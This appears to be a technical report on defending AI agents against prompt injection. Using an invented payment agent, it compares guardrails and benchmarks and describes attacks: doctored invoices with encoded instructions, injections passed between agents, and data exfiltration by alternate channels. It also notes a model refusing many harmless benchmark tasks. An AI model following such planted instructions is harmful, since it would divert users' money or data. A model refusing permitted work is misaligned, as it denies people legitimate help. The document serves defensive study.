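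The delay is short even on the larger version, although Meta measured it on an A100, a data centre processor that a small firm might have to rent. The smaller version is nearly five times as fast but does much worse on text in other languages, with an AUC of 0.942 on Meta's multilingual test.

These error rates come from a private collection of jailbreaks, not from Meta's production traffic. If they held for the firm's 10,000 invoices, the larger version would catch about 49 of the 50 doctored ones and raise about 100 false alarms a year, or two a week. But an invoice with several pages of terms might fill five segments, and each segment could trigger a false alarm. If the errors are independent, 4.9% of harmless five-segment invoices would trigger at least one (1 − 0.99^5), or about 490 invoices a year if all of them were that long.

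PromptGuard was less effective at protecting agents. Its larger version prevented 81.2% of AgentDojo's indirect injection attacks at a threshold that reduced utility by 3%. Three competing classifiers prevented between 13% and 22%. Meta warns that attackers can design attacks to evade PromptGuard, and Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks defeated all four filters they tested.

Adding the other parts of LlamaFirewall helps. According to DeepLearning.AI's news report *Cybersecurity for Agents*, LlamaFirewall cut the attack success rate (ASR) on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.7%. AlignmentCheck caught 83% of attacks with a false positive rate of 2.5%. At that rate, checking the million tool calls in the earlier example would produce about 25,000 false alarms.

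### A model that judges each tool call

A guardrail that examines the agent's proposed action can take the clerk's request into account, whereas a classifier that reads only the invoice can't. In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained TS-Guard, a language model with seven billion parameters, to do this in four steps.

1. The agent proposes a tool call, and the harness holds it.
2. TS-Guard reads the user's request, the steps so far, the proposed call and the descriptions of the tools.
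3. It writes a short analysis and answers three questions: whether the request is harmful, whether the call is connected to an attack in outside text, and whether the call is safe, possibly unsafe or clearly unsafe.
4. If the call looks unsafe, the harness gives the agent this analysis in place of a tool result, and the agent can choose another step.

LlamaFirewall, by contrast, stops the whole run when it detects an attack. Mou and colleagues compared the two responses on AgentDojo, using agents built on GPT-4o and on the open-weight model Qwen2.5-14B.

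| Guardrail | GPT-4o: ASR | GPT-4o: utility | Qwen2.5-14B: ASR | Qwen2.5-14B: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.16% | 26.87% | 17.59% | 42.57% |
| LlamaFirewall, with GPT-4o-mini as judge | 3.02% | 24.47% | 2.84% | 33.82% |
| LlamaFirewall, with TS-Guard as judge | 0.95% | 20.79% | 1.05% | 36.46% |
| TS-Guard with feedback | 1.16% | 42.78% | 1.79% | 42.72% |

The last two rows use the same judge, so the difference in utility comes mostly from what happens after an alarm. Stopping the run also ends the clerk's task, whereas an agent that receives feedback can ignore the planted line and finish. More detailed feedback also prevented more attacks. On indirect injections from another benchmark, Agent Security Bench (ASB), the full analysis lowered the Qwen agent's ASR from 86.5% to 7.0%, while a safety rating alone lowered it to 26.0%.

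Mou and colleagues also tested guard models on 1,220 single steps from AgentDojo runs, of which 352 were unsafe. They report accuracy and recall (the share of unsafe steps caught). Readers can calculate the miss rate and false positive rate from these figures.

| Guard model | Miss rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| TS-Guard | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o, with TS-Guard's instructions | 0% | 62% |
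| Llama Guard 3 | 78% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3Guard | 98% | 1.5% |

GPT-4o flagged most of the harmless steps along with all the unsafe ones. Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, which were built to detect harmful content in conversations, missed most injections because an instruction to send money is not offensive or dangerous in itself. Adding a content filter to an agent therefore probably won't stop doctored invoices.

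Even TS-Guard's false-alarm rate of 7.4% is high for everyday work. An agent that makes 30 harmless tool calls to prepare the week's payments would have a 90% chance of at least one false alarm. If one call in 10,000 were hostile, only about one alarm in 800 would be real. The false-alarm rate may be lower in ordinary use, because many of the harmless steps in the test came from runs that contained an injection. Mou and colleagues found that an injection elsewhere in a run makes many guard models flag harmless steps.

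TS-Guard's false positive rate also varied widely between tests. It was 4.0% on steps from ASB but 46% on steps from AgentHarm, where the safe steps come from harmless requests. Both rates count steps rated "possibly unsafe" as flagged. A developer could flag only steps rated "clearly unsafe", but the miss rate on AgentDojo would then rise from 10.5% to 47%.

Each check by the guard model took 1.36 seconds, or about 41 seconds for 30 calls. GPT-4o took 1.98 seconds in the same role, and AGrail, a multi-step guardrail, took 8.75 seconds. The guard's feedback lengthened the agent's context by 36% when the agent used GPT-4o and by 89% when it used Qwen. The developer also has to run the guard model. Agents with feedback needed fewer steps per task (3.8 on average instead of 6.4 for GPT-4o) because they no longer spent steps on the attacker's goal, so there would be no such saving without an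 attack.

TS-Guard reads the attacker's text as part of the agent's history, so an attacker could write that text to mislead the guard as well as the agent. TS-Guard also cannot detect a forged account number if nothing in the history contradicts it. The agent receives the guard's analysis only as more text, and Mou and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may not fully take it into account.

### Separating the plan from the data

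PromptGuard and TS-Guard both depend on a model recognising an attack. CaMeL limits what an attack can do even if no model recognises it. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL uses two language models. A privileged model plans the work from the user's request, and a quarantined model reads untrusted data but can't call tools.

1. The privileged model reads the clerk's request and the tool descriptions, but no invoices. It writes a short program that searches the inbox, extracts the supplier and amount from each invoice, looks up the supplier, and drafts a payment to the account on file.
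2. An interpreter, the software that executes the program, runs it line by line. When the program needs something from an invoice, the interpreter asks the quarantined model to extract it.
3. The interpreter records the origin of every value.
4. Before each tool call, it checks the values against the developer's policies. One policy might require the account number in a draft payment to come from the supplier database.

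The planted line can't make the agent edit a supplier record, because the program contains no such step and the model that wrote it had no access to the line. Rewording the line can't add a step either. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity, meaning that only trusted information determines which sequences of tool calls are possible.

The attacker can still corrupt data within the plan. If the invoice leads the quarantined model to return €42,000 instead of €4,200, the program will draft a payment for the wrong sum unless a policy prevents it. Untrusted data can also determine which planned branch the program takes. If the firm wants the agent to update account numbers when suppliers announce a change, the program will contain a branch for doing so, and a doctored invoice can trigger it.

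CaMeL also assumes that the user's request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, so it does not protect against a dishonest manager or a malicious tool description. Because of a known flaw, its interpreter can treat a value as trusted even though an untrusted condition determined it, so the guarantee holds for the design but not fully for the current software.

The main drawback is lost flexibility. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes CaMeL's task performance on AgentDojo as comparable to that of an undefended agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a larger loss on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks for teams of agents. Across five models, giving every agent CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

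Most failures happened because the program was fully written before the agent had seen any data. If an invoice mentions a credit note in a separate email, an ordinary agent can look for it, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if the planner included that step in the program. In some runs, an agent couldn't find data for the requested period and returned data for a nearby one, and the program continued with the wrong figures.

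Before running an agent with CaMeL, developers must also write the policies and document the exact format of each tool's output. The planner needs the format because it writes code to handle results before seeing them. The slowdown from CaMeL should depend mainly on how many documents the quarantined model has to read, because the planner doesn't need to run again after every tool result.

### When one agent instructs another

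CaMeL's guarantee can fail when several agents work together, even if each agent uses CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which an orchestrator agent gives tasks to a database agent and a messaging agent. They asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the applicants' data to an outside address.

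The database agent and the orchestrator followed their original plans, because neither agent's planner received the planted text. But the orchestrator put the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated everything in that request as coming from its user, so its planner read the instruction and added a step that emailed the data to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

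They also prove that in any system with at least two agents and one tool whose output is untrusted, some user request will cause one agent to pass that output to another as an instruction. The proof assumes only that users can ask for tasks in which one tool's result feeds into the next.

Multi-CaMeL splits each request between agents into a message, which contains instructions the receiving agent's planner can read, and variables, which contain data the planner can't see. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output and keeps the record of each value's origin when the value passes between agents.

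Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on MultiAgentDojo, a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. They ran each model on 949 attacked tasks under each of three conditions.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
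| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average ASR | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

With CaMeL in each agent, the average attack success rate of 0.2% corresponds to about nine of 4,745 attacks, all of which involved boundary laundering. Multi-CaMeL lowered task completion on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 points on average, or 0.85 points for the two strongest models. A firm that already accepts CaMeL's loss of utility therefore has little reason to avoid Multi-CaMeL if its agents instruct each other. The test does not show that either version improves security for GPT-5.5, because no attack on that model succeeded even without them.

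### Guardrails compared on the same tests

Most guardrail developers report results on tests they chose themselves. Kachuee and colleagues ran MAS-Guard and eight other defences on the same six benchmarks, with agents built on three models. MAS-Guard is their own system, so how they set up the comparison matters.

MAS-Guard checks both the activity within each agent and the communication between agents. Within each agent, a separate model, Google's Gemma-4-26B, checks user messages and tool results for injections, and checks whether the user's request supports each action that changes something. Between agents, MAS-Guard enforces rules about which agents may communicate, in what format and on which topics. The developer lists the permitted routes between agents in a central configuration and writes an "agent charter" for each role that sets its formats, topics and capabilities.

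These results are for GPT-5.6-Terra. Kachuee and colleagues measured utility on tasks without attacks. The third column, recalculated from their published scores, leaves out OverThink, a benchmark whose attacks only make a model waste time reasoning.

| Guardrail | How it works | ASR without OverThink | ASR on all six | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 23.0% | 27.1% | 50.0% |
| MAS-Guard | Model checks plus rules for each agent | 7.5% | 4.8% | 48.4% |
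| ToolSafe | Judges each tool call | 8.7% | 10.6% | 40.5% |
| AgentDoG | Audits the record of the run | 11.9% | 13.0% | 25.5% |
| FIDES | Keeps untrusted data from the planner | 12.6% | 8.2% | 43.3% |
| Delimiter | Marks untrusted text in the context | 13.5% | 9.0% | 45.1% |
| LlamaFirewall | Scans text and audits reasoning | 14.9% | 22.1% | 48.5% |
| Sandwich | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | 20.4% | 26.3% | 50.1% |

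OverThink attacks make up 35% of the attacked cases, so they have a large effect on the overall rates. MAS-Guard stopped all of them, while LlamaFirewall stopped almost none. The rates without OverThink are more relevant to a firm that cares more about diverted payments than wasted computing time. MAS-Guard still has the lowest rate when OverThink is excluded, but its lead over ToolSafe shrinks from 5.8 points to 1.2. Its advantage in utility remains large.

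Kachuee and colleagues also tailored MAS-Guard to each benchmark, using a coding agent to write its charters and configuration from the benchmark's documentation and sample cases that were separate from the test cases. A firm could write similar rules for its own agents, but the comparison is partly between a tailored guardrail and untailored ones, and it can't show how MAS-Guard would perform with hastily written charters. ToolSafe had an advantage on ASB because Mou and colleagues trained TS-Guard partly on data from that benchmark.

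Results for single benchmarks are more useful than the averages because they show which attacks each design handles well. FIDES, which resembles CaMeL, lowered the attack success rate from 24.0% to 1.2% on attacks that spread between agents and from 23.1% to zero on leaks of private data. On ASB, it lowered the rate only from 44.6% to 39.3%. ASB includes attacks in the user's own message and in the agent's memory, and keeping outside data away from the planner doesn't help if the attack arrives through a trusted channel.

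Kachuee and colleagues also tested MAS-Guard with parts of it switched off. On their own, the checks within each agent lowered the ASR from 27.1% to 7.8%. Fixed rules about routes, formats and capabilities lowered it only to 26.4%, probably because most of the attacks used channels and tools that the agents were allowed to use. Such rules offer little protection if they leave the agent with every tool the attacker needs, but permissions can still help, since a firm can often remove a dangerous tool entirely.

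### Whether guardrail benchmarks are hard enough

The measured effect of the same guardrail can vary widely between studies. LlamaFirewall cut the ASR by about 90% in the AgentDojo results that *Cybersecurity for Agents* reports and by 95% in Mou and colleagues' test with GPT-4o. In Kachuee and colleagues' comparison, it cut the ASR by only 18% with GPT-5.6-Terra and 45% with Grok-4.3. These figures could all be correct, because the studies used different agents, attacks and settings. For the same reason, a developer can't use them to predict how much LlamaFirewall would cut the ASR for a new agent.

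Many tests are too easy for current models. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in MultiAgentDojo without a guardrail. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who reported this result, warn that it may reflect weak attacks rather than immunity. When BrowseSafe++ let the attacker revise each injection, attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded in 65% of tasks. Kachuee and colleagues tested three models. Two leaked almost nothing on a benchmark of database attacks, and the third was already immune to the OverThink attack.

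If an agent's attack success rate (ASR) is already zero without a guardrail, the test can't distinguish a good guardrail from a useless one. Test scores also can't help a developer choose between guardrails that all reach zero. For example, SecureGARD has an ASR of 0% on the AgentDojo, ASB and AgentDyn benchmarks, and Multi-CaMeL has 0% on its version of AgentDojo.

A perfect score may also mean that the benchmark lacks the attacks a guardrail is weak against. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran Multi-CaMeL without any of the data policies that protect it against false amounts and other corrupted values, yet no attack succeeded in any of the 4,745 runs. If many of the attacks had tried to corrupt data within a legitimate plan, some should have worked, so the benchmark probably contains few of that kind.

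Utility scores can be unreliable too. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks in MultiAgentDojo, possibly because it associated the well-known test environment with attacks. That count is hard to reconcile with the 69% of harmless tasks the model completed without CaMeL, unless the refusals came from a different test condition. Refusals triggered by the benchmark itself would make it hard to measure how a guardrail affects real work.

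Developers can avoid some of these problems by testing the guardrail separately from the agent. The firm could collect doctored invoices that fooled weaker models, give them directly to the guardrail, and count how many it misses. This works even if the firm's own model would have resisted them all. Since attackers adapt, the firm should also let a tester revise the invoices that the guardrail catches.

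The false positive rate is easier to measure, because the firm has plenty of harmless invoices. MAS-Guard has a "shadow" mode that records what it would have done but doesn't interfere, and a developer can build the same thing for any guardrail. If 600 independent harmless invoices produced no false alarms, the 95% upper limit on the false positive rate would be about 0.5%, by the 3/n rule. At 10,000 invoices a year, the firm would process that many in about three weeks.

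## Turning weak attack categories into specific guardrails

Developers have good reason to put guardrails where an agent is weakest. Results for each attack category can show where that is, but each category contains only some of the test cases, and attacks in the category with the highest attack success rate (ASR) may do little damage.

### Four ways to break down a score

Suppose a doctored invoice fools the payment agent in a test. The attacker encoded an instruction in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits, and put it in the invoice's notes. The agent decoded the instruction, did not compare the invoice with the order, and drafted a payment to the attacker's account. The developer can classify this failure in four ways, and each suggests a different fix.

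| Breakdown | This failure | Possible fix |
|---|---|---|
| Route of entry | Uploaded invoice | Keep invoice text away from the model that plans the work |
| Technique | Encoded instruction | Decode text before scanning it |
| Attacker's goal | Diverted payment | Allow payments only to accounts on file |
| Type of failure | Skipped check | Hold each payment until the agent has matched it with an order |

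Decoding helps only against encoded instructions, while the rule about accounts stops any attempt to pay an unknown account, whatever the route or technique. So when an attack has to end in one particular action, the attacker's goal is usually the best guide to the strongest guardrail. The route and technique matter more when there is no single action to block, as with a misleading summary. Routes can differ a great deal, as AGENTS4D found with external skills and tool services.

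The breakdown should come from the model and kind of agent the developer plans to use. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, attacks succeeded on average 4.82% of the time against agents that call tools and 3.13% against agents that operate a computer through its screen. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the opposite pattern, with rates of 8.9% and 16.2%, so a developer using that model who relied on the average would guard the wrong kind of agent.

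Some breakdowns show little difference between attack categories. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) tests attacks that plant false entries in an agent's long-term memory. Across the attacker's three goals, the success rate ranged from 27.7% to 28.8% against GPT-5.5 and from 8.0% to 12.4% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Against these attacks, switching from GPT-5.5 to Claude Sonnet 4.6 would help more than adding a guardrail against any one goal.

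Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, propose six classes of attack technique based on what the attacker changes in the text. An attacker can manipulate the instruction itself, imitate a trusted source such as a system message, disguise the text, give the model a reason to comply, invent a situation such as a game, or dictate the form of the reply. They labelled 8,663 attack templates from public datasets and found that common agent benchmarks cover only some of these classes. InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench (ASB) make substantial use of two classes, and AgentDojo of four. None of the three includes an attack that invents a situation, so a good score on them doesn't measure resistance to that class.

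Most attacks also combine techniques. If disguised attacks succeed 30% of the time, the cause may be a fake system message that many of them contain. *Gandalf the Red* (2025), which analyses attacks from an earlier Lakera game, warns that raw success rates by category also depend on which models and defences the attackers faced. A developer can avoid both problems by writing each attack in two versions, with and without the disguise, and running both on the same tasks.

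### What 21 cases can show

Each application in b3 has 21 attacks. If two of 21 attacks in a category succeed in a developer's own test, the attack success rate is 9.5%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 2.7% to 28.9%. That interval is too wide to tell whether the category is one of the agent's strongest or one of its weakest.

The problem grows when the developer looks for the worst of many categories. Suppose there are ten categories of 21 independent cases, and attacks in every category have a true success rate of 10%. There is an 81% chance that at least one category will show four or more successes (19% or higher) and a 69% chance that at least one will show none. A developer who guarded the worst category and ignored the best would be responding to differences that arose by chance.

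One remedy is partial pooling, which moves a category's estimate towards the average of related categories:

estimated ASR = (k + νμ) / (n + ν)

Here k is the number of successes in n cases, μ is the average ASR of the related categories, and ν is the number of cases that this average is weighted as. Suppose two of 21 attacks through PDF invoices succeed, while attacks through other attachments succeed 20% of the time. If ν is 20, the estimate for PDFs is (2 + 4) / 41, or 14.6%. With 20 successes in 210 cases, it would be 10.4%, because the category's own results count for more as they accumulate.

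*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates μ and ν from the data. It pools results within each domain but not across domains. For the payment agent, PDFs and spreadsheets might form one domain because the agent reads both the same way. External skills belong in a separate domain because the agent treats them as instructions.

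The other remedy is for the developer to collect more cases where the result would change the design. Suppose the firm would buy an invoice scanner if the ASR were above 5%. The interval from 2.7% to 28.9% includes 5%, so the firm can't yet tell. If ten of 100 new attacks succeed, the total is 12 of 121 and the interval runs from 5.8% to 16.5%, so the firm should buy the scanner. But the firm has no reason to measure attacks that depend on a tool it plans to remove because the agent doesn't need it.

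### Which category to fix first

A category matters more if the agent meets it often or if each success does a lot of damage:

expected loss per year = attacks met per year × ASR × loss per success

In this invented example, the firm has opened a help chat to suppliers and lets staff install skills from a public collection.

| Attack | Met per year | ASR | Loss per success | Expected loss per year |
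|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious skill copies the firm's records | 0.02 | 80% | €50,000 | €800 |
| Supplier extracts the agent's instructions through the chat | 40 | 45% | €50 | €900 |
| Doctored invoice diverts a payment | 50 | 9.5% | €4,200 | €20,000 |

Doctored invoices have the lowest ASR but by far the largest expected loss. If the 9.5% comes from two successes in 21 cases, the expected loss could range from about €5,600 to €61,000. Even the low end is six times the loss from the chat, so the firm doesn't need more test cases to know it should start with invoices. It might still ban outside skills the same day, since a ban costs almost nothing.

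The rate at which an agent encounters attacks is harder to estimate than the ASR. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan that found over 12,000 injections in 1.2 billion web addresses, or about one in 100,000. According to *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), most injections on web pages are meant to disrupt AI systems or stop them from reusing the page's content, and attempts to steal data are less common. These figures are a starting point for an agent that browses widely, but they are of little use for one that reads an accounts inbox, because a thief chooses which firm to email. The mix of attacks in a benchmark can't be used instead, because it depends on which attacks the designers chose to write.

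Attacks counted in the same score can also do different amounts of damage. NIST tested five injection tasks and found an average ASR of 57%, which rose to 80% with 25 attempts at each. Getting the agent to run a malicious script succeeded often and could enable further attacks, while mass data theft succeeded less often. In a test of a six-agent system, *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports a 43% ASR for attacks through tool results and 28% for attacks that spread through the agent in charge of the others. The attacks that spread did more damage per success because they compromised the whole system.

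A firm that can't put a price on each outcome can rank outcomes instead. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) uses a seven-level scale based on whether an action can be undone, affects other people and gives someone new access. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) rates likelihood and impact on coarse scales and multiplies them. It also covers harm without an attacker, as in a scenario where a personal assistant writes a faulty database command and corrupts customers' bookings. Giving the assistant read-only access lowers the risk from High to Moderate. Those ratings are expert judgements, so they are quick to produce but hard to check.

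### From types of failure to checks on tool calls

*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu et al., 2026) derives specific guardrails from types of failure. Its benchmark, GuardianAgentBench, has 580 scenarios in six areas of office work, including email, finance and customer service. Each contains a user's request, simulated tool results and the tool calls the agent should make. An agent passes if it makes the right calls and gives a correct answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges both, and agreed with human reviewers on 56 of 60 sampled cases.

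The researchers ran six models in three agent frameworks, which are ready-made harnesses. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.5 on the Vectara platform, was 74.8% accurate overall. Seven of the eight researchers work for Vectara, but the results don't clearly favour its platform, where three models did best and the other three did worst.

The types of failure differed between models. These figures are for the LlamaIndex framework, and the last four columns show shares of each model's failures. The few remaining failures are calls made in the wrong order.

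| Model | Overall accuracy | Omitted a required call | Repeated a call | Chose the wrong tool | Missing or invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.7% | 45.8% | 22.3% | 15.3% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.3% | 52.1% | 20.5% | 13.7% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 70.8% | 57.2% | 21.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.8% | 39.6% | 28.7% | 14.6% | 12.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.1% | 55.4% | 22.2% | 13.1% | 8.2% |
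| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.2% | 38.8% | 29.5% | 23.6% | 4.8% |

Naik and colleagues conclude that stronger models mostly omit required calls, while weaker ones choose wrong tools or repeat calls. GPT-OSS-120B is an exception, because it is one of the weaker models but mostly omits calls. Omission was the most common single type of failure for every model. Omissions made up a smaller share of DeepSeek's failures than of Opus's, but DeepSeek had more failures in total, so it probably omitted calls in more scenarios.

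The researchers built three checks from these results:

1. A coverage check looks for a required call that the agent has skipped.
2. A relevance check looks for repeated or unnecessary calls.
3. An argument check looks for missing or invalid values, such as a missing customer number.

No check covers calls made in the wrong order, which made up at most 4.4% of any model's failures. All three checks use Claude Sonnet 4.5 and run before each round of tool calls. If one finds a problem, the agent receives an explanation and can try again up to twice. If the second retry also fails, the system blocks the call and alerts a person. For example, if the payment agent tried to draft a payment without looking up the order, the coverage check could send it back to do the lookup.

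The checks raised accuracy by 2.8 to 7.7 points compared with no defence. Adding safety instructions to the system prompt had an effect of −0.3 to +5.5 points. The checks did better than the instructions for every model, and the widest reported gap was 5.3 points, for Claude Opus 4.5.

For Opus on LlamaIndex, the checks fixed 30 of the 151 scenarios it had failed (19.9%) and broke two of the 429 it had passed (0.5%). Random variation between runs can't explain this difference, because it would break about as many scenarios as it fixed. The 0.5% leaves out every false alarm after which the agent tried again and passed, so it isn't comparable with the false positive rates of other guardrails. Those alarms still slow the agent down.

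Four-fifths of the failures remained. One likely reason is that the checks run only when the agent proposes a tool call, so an agent that stops too early may never trigger the coverage check.

Most of this evidence concerns reliability. In 398 of the 580 scenarios, nothing goes wrong with the tools. The other 182 are labelled "adversarial", but four of the five kinds are error messages, missing data, very long results and several matches for one search. Only the fifth, prompt injection, involves an attacker. If the five kinds are equally common, about 36 scenarios, or 6% of the total, contain an attack. The reported gains combine all the scenarios, so they don't show that the checks stop injections. A firm could use the checks to catch duplicate payments and skipped steps, but it would need separate evidence that they stop attacks through doctored invoices.

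### Matching weak categories to guardrails

The evidence for matching a guardrail to a weak category ranges from large tests to expert judgement.

| Weak category | Guardrail | Source | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text that imitates system messages or tool results | Mark untrusted text in the context | Kachuee and colleagues | ASR fell from 23.0% to 13.5% on a mix of attacks |
| Disguised instructions | Decode text before scanning it | Damianakis and Psounis | Reasoning from how the attack works |
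| False claims of authority | Confirm the claim outside the conversation | Damianakis and Psounis | Reasoning from how the attack works |
| Instructions planted in web pages | Detector trained on pages with and without the attack | *BrowseSafe++* | False positive rate of 1.35% to 7.40%, compared with 19% to 21% for GPT-5.5 as a detector |
| Instructions passed between agents | Keep tool results away from every agent's planner | Peters-Gill and colleagues | ASR fell from 0.2% to 0.0% |
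| Data theft through several tools | Limit recipients and clean links in replies | Van hamme and colleagues | Expert rating fell from Very High to Moderate |
| Mistaken database edits | Read-only access | Van hamme and colleagues | Expert rating fell from High to Moderate |
| Omitted, repeated or faulty tool calls | Check each call before it runs | Naik and colleagues | Accuracy rose by 2.8 to 7.7 points |

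Guardrails have weak categories too. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested two of Meta's guardrails on a large collection of attacks. Llama Guard caught 97.4% of harmful requests but only 27.4% of indirect injections. PromptGuard 2 caught every attempt to extract hidden instructions but only 37.3% of indirect injections. Fomin works for the security company Zenity and was comparing them with his own detector, but the differences between categories don't depend on that comparison.

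### When attackers change category

If only the weak categories are guarded, attackers may move to the others. Suppose an attacker can get data out of an agent by three routes, with success rates of 30%, 20% and 15%. Closing the easiest route lowers the average success rate from 22% to 12% for attackers who pick a route at random. An attacker who knows which route is easiest still succeeds 20% of the time, down from 30%.

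Van hamme and colleagues describe a case in which a malicious customer emails a personal assistant to get other customers' records. Cutting off network access for the assistant's commands leaves the risk at Very High, because the assistant can still send the records by email or put them in an image link that the owner's messaging app opens automatically. The risk falls to Moderate only when the developer restricts email recipients and cleans the links as well.

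In a test by Owiredu-Ashley, removing the email tool from an agent built on GPT-4o mini lowered its measured attack success rate from 40% to 0%. In one run, however, the agent sent the attacker's content by inviting the attacker to a calendar event instead. The benchmark counted that run as safe because it checked only for an email.

Attackers who face defences also seem to prefer techniques that are less common in benchmarks. Damianakis and Psounis compared ordinary benchmark attacks with 4,000 templates from the LLMail-Inject contest, where people attacked a defended email assistant. Disguised text appeared in 69% of the contest templates and 5% of the benchmark attacks. Text imitating a trusted source appeared in 76% of the contest templates and 35% of the benchmark attacks. These figures show how often attackers tried each technique rather than how often it worked, and only about 2% of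 the contest's distinct submissions succeeded. The tasks also differed, so the defences may not explain the whole difference.

The objection is strongest against guardrails that cover one route or technique, and weaker against a rule that blocks the harmful outcome, because an attack has to reach that outcome whichever route it takes. If the payment system accepts only accounts on file, rewording the invoice or hiding the instruction in a spreadsheet won't get a new account number accepted. The thief would have to change the supplier record first, so the firm must protect that record too.

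Narrow guardrails are still worthwhile against attackers who don't adapt, especially if they take little effort to build and run. The firm could put a broad limit on each outcome that would cause serious loss, then add narrow guardrails for common attacks that the limits don't cover. After each addition, it should test every category again, including those that looked strong.

### Guardrails that fit only the benchmark

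Many training collections contain datasets made up entirely of attacks or entirely of harmless text, so a dataset's format can predict the label. A guardrail trained on them can also do well on the benchmark by recognising these formats, even if it has learned little about attacks.

Fomin used 18 datasets to measure how much a detector's performance drops on datasets it wasn't trained on. The detector had an AUC of 0.997 on new examples from its training datasets, but 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn and tested on that. On one dataset, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1%. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites similar findings from other work, including that several commercial detectors fail on indirect attacks.

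The drop can be much larger. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the guard model Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of public prompts correctly, but only 33.8% of the 145 prompts written for the study. The new prompts may also have been harder, but every guard model tested did substantially worse on them.

GuardianAgentBench has a milder version of this problem. Naik and colleagues designed their checks after studying failures on the benchmark, then measured the gains on the same scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also generated the scenarios, judged the results and ran the checks, so the checks and the judging may use the same standard for a correct answer. Rules as general as "don't omit a required call" are less likely than a trained detector to overfit to one benchmark, but the 19.9% recovery rate is probably somewhat optimistic.

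### Retesting on cases held back

Developers can detect this problem by holding back some cases until the guardrail is finished. Splitting the cases at random isn't enough, because near-copies of the same attack will end up in both sets.

1. Group the test invoices by technique and by the document they are based on.
2. Hold back whole groups, along with harmless invoices that look similar.
3. Design the guardrail using only the remaining groups.
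4. Run the held-back cases with and without the guardrail, and compare the results for each category.

Suppose the firm has 200 doctored invoices, ten for each of 20 techniques, and holds back eight techniques when designing its guardrail. Without the guardrail, 24 of the 120 design cases and 16 of the 80 held-back cases succeed, or 20% of each. With it, the ASR falls to 2.5% (three cases) on the design techniques but only to 12.5% (ten cases) on the held-back ones. The 12.5% is the better guide to new attacks, although eight techniques are too few for a precise estimate.

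If the firm then uses the ten failures to improve the guardrail, those invoices become design cases, and it needs new ones for the next test. It should also read the remaining failures and compare their severity, as well as count them. When Owiredu-Ashley marked untrusted text for an agent built on GPT-4o mini, the ASR fell from 48% to 40%, but the number of runs at the two highest levels of harm rose from one to three. Those counts are too small to show that the marking caused the increase, but the ASR alone would not have revealed it.

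Held-back cases are also useful for testing attacks. NIST worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks on one set of tasks and tried them on another. The attack success rate rose from 11% for the best existing attack to 81%, so the new attacks didn't just exploit quirks of the tasks used to develop them.

*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) describes a detector that did poorly on encoded instructions and on instructions split into pieces. Adding 24 training examples of these attacks raised its accuracy from 80.6% to 97.6% on attacks built from templates that weren't among those examples. But the training data contained no harmless text in encoded or split form, so the detector may have learned to treat all such text as an attack. A firm that made the same repair would have to test the detector on ordinary invoices with long reference codes or encoded attachments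 before letting it block payments.

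## How much runtime protection to deploy

Once a firm has chosen a model and identified its weaknesses, the firm has to decide how much to spend on guardrails. That depends on the residual risk, which is the harm expected from attacks that neither the model nor any guardrail stops.

### Calculating residual risk

A guardrail adds a fourth factor to the formula for expected loss:

expected harm per year = N × a × m × D

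As before, N is the number of attacks the agent faces in a year, a is the model's attack success rate (ASR), and D is the damage per successful attack. The new factor, m, is the guardrail's miss rate on the attacks that succeed against the model.

A guardrail's published miss rate normally covers all attacks, including those that would have failed against the model anyway. Catching those attacks prevents no harm, so the overall miss rate is the wrong number to use for m.

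Suppose the firm tests 1,000 doctored invoices. 100 of them fool the model, and the guardrail, tested separately, misses 100. If these failures are unrelated, the guardrail will miss about ten of the 100 invoices that fooled the model, so about 1% of attacks will get past both. If the model and the guardrail fail on the same 100 invoices, the guardrail adds nothing and 10% get through. If they never fail on the same invoice, nothing gets through. The separate test results are the same in all three cases.

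With g for the guardrail's overall miss rate and ρ for the correlation between the two kinds of failure,

share of attacks that get past both = a × g + ρ√(a(1 − a) × g(1 − g))

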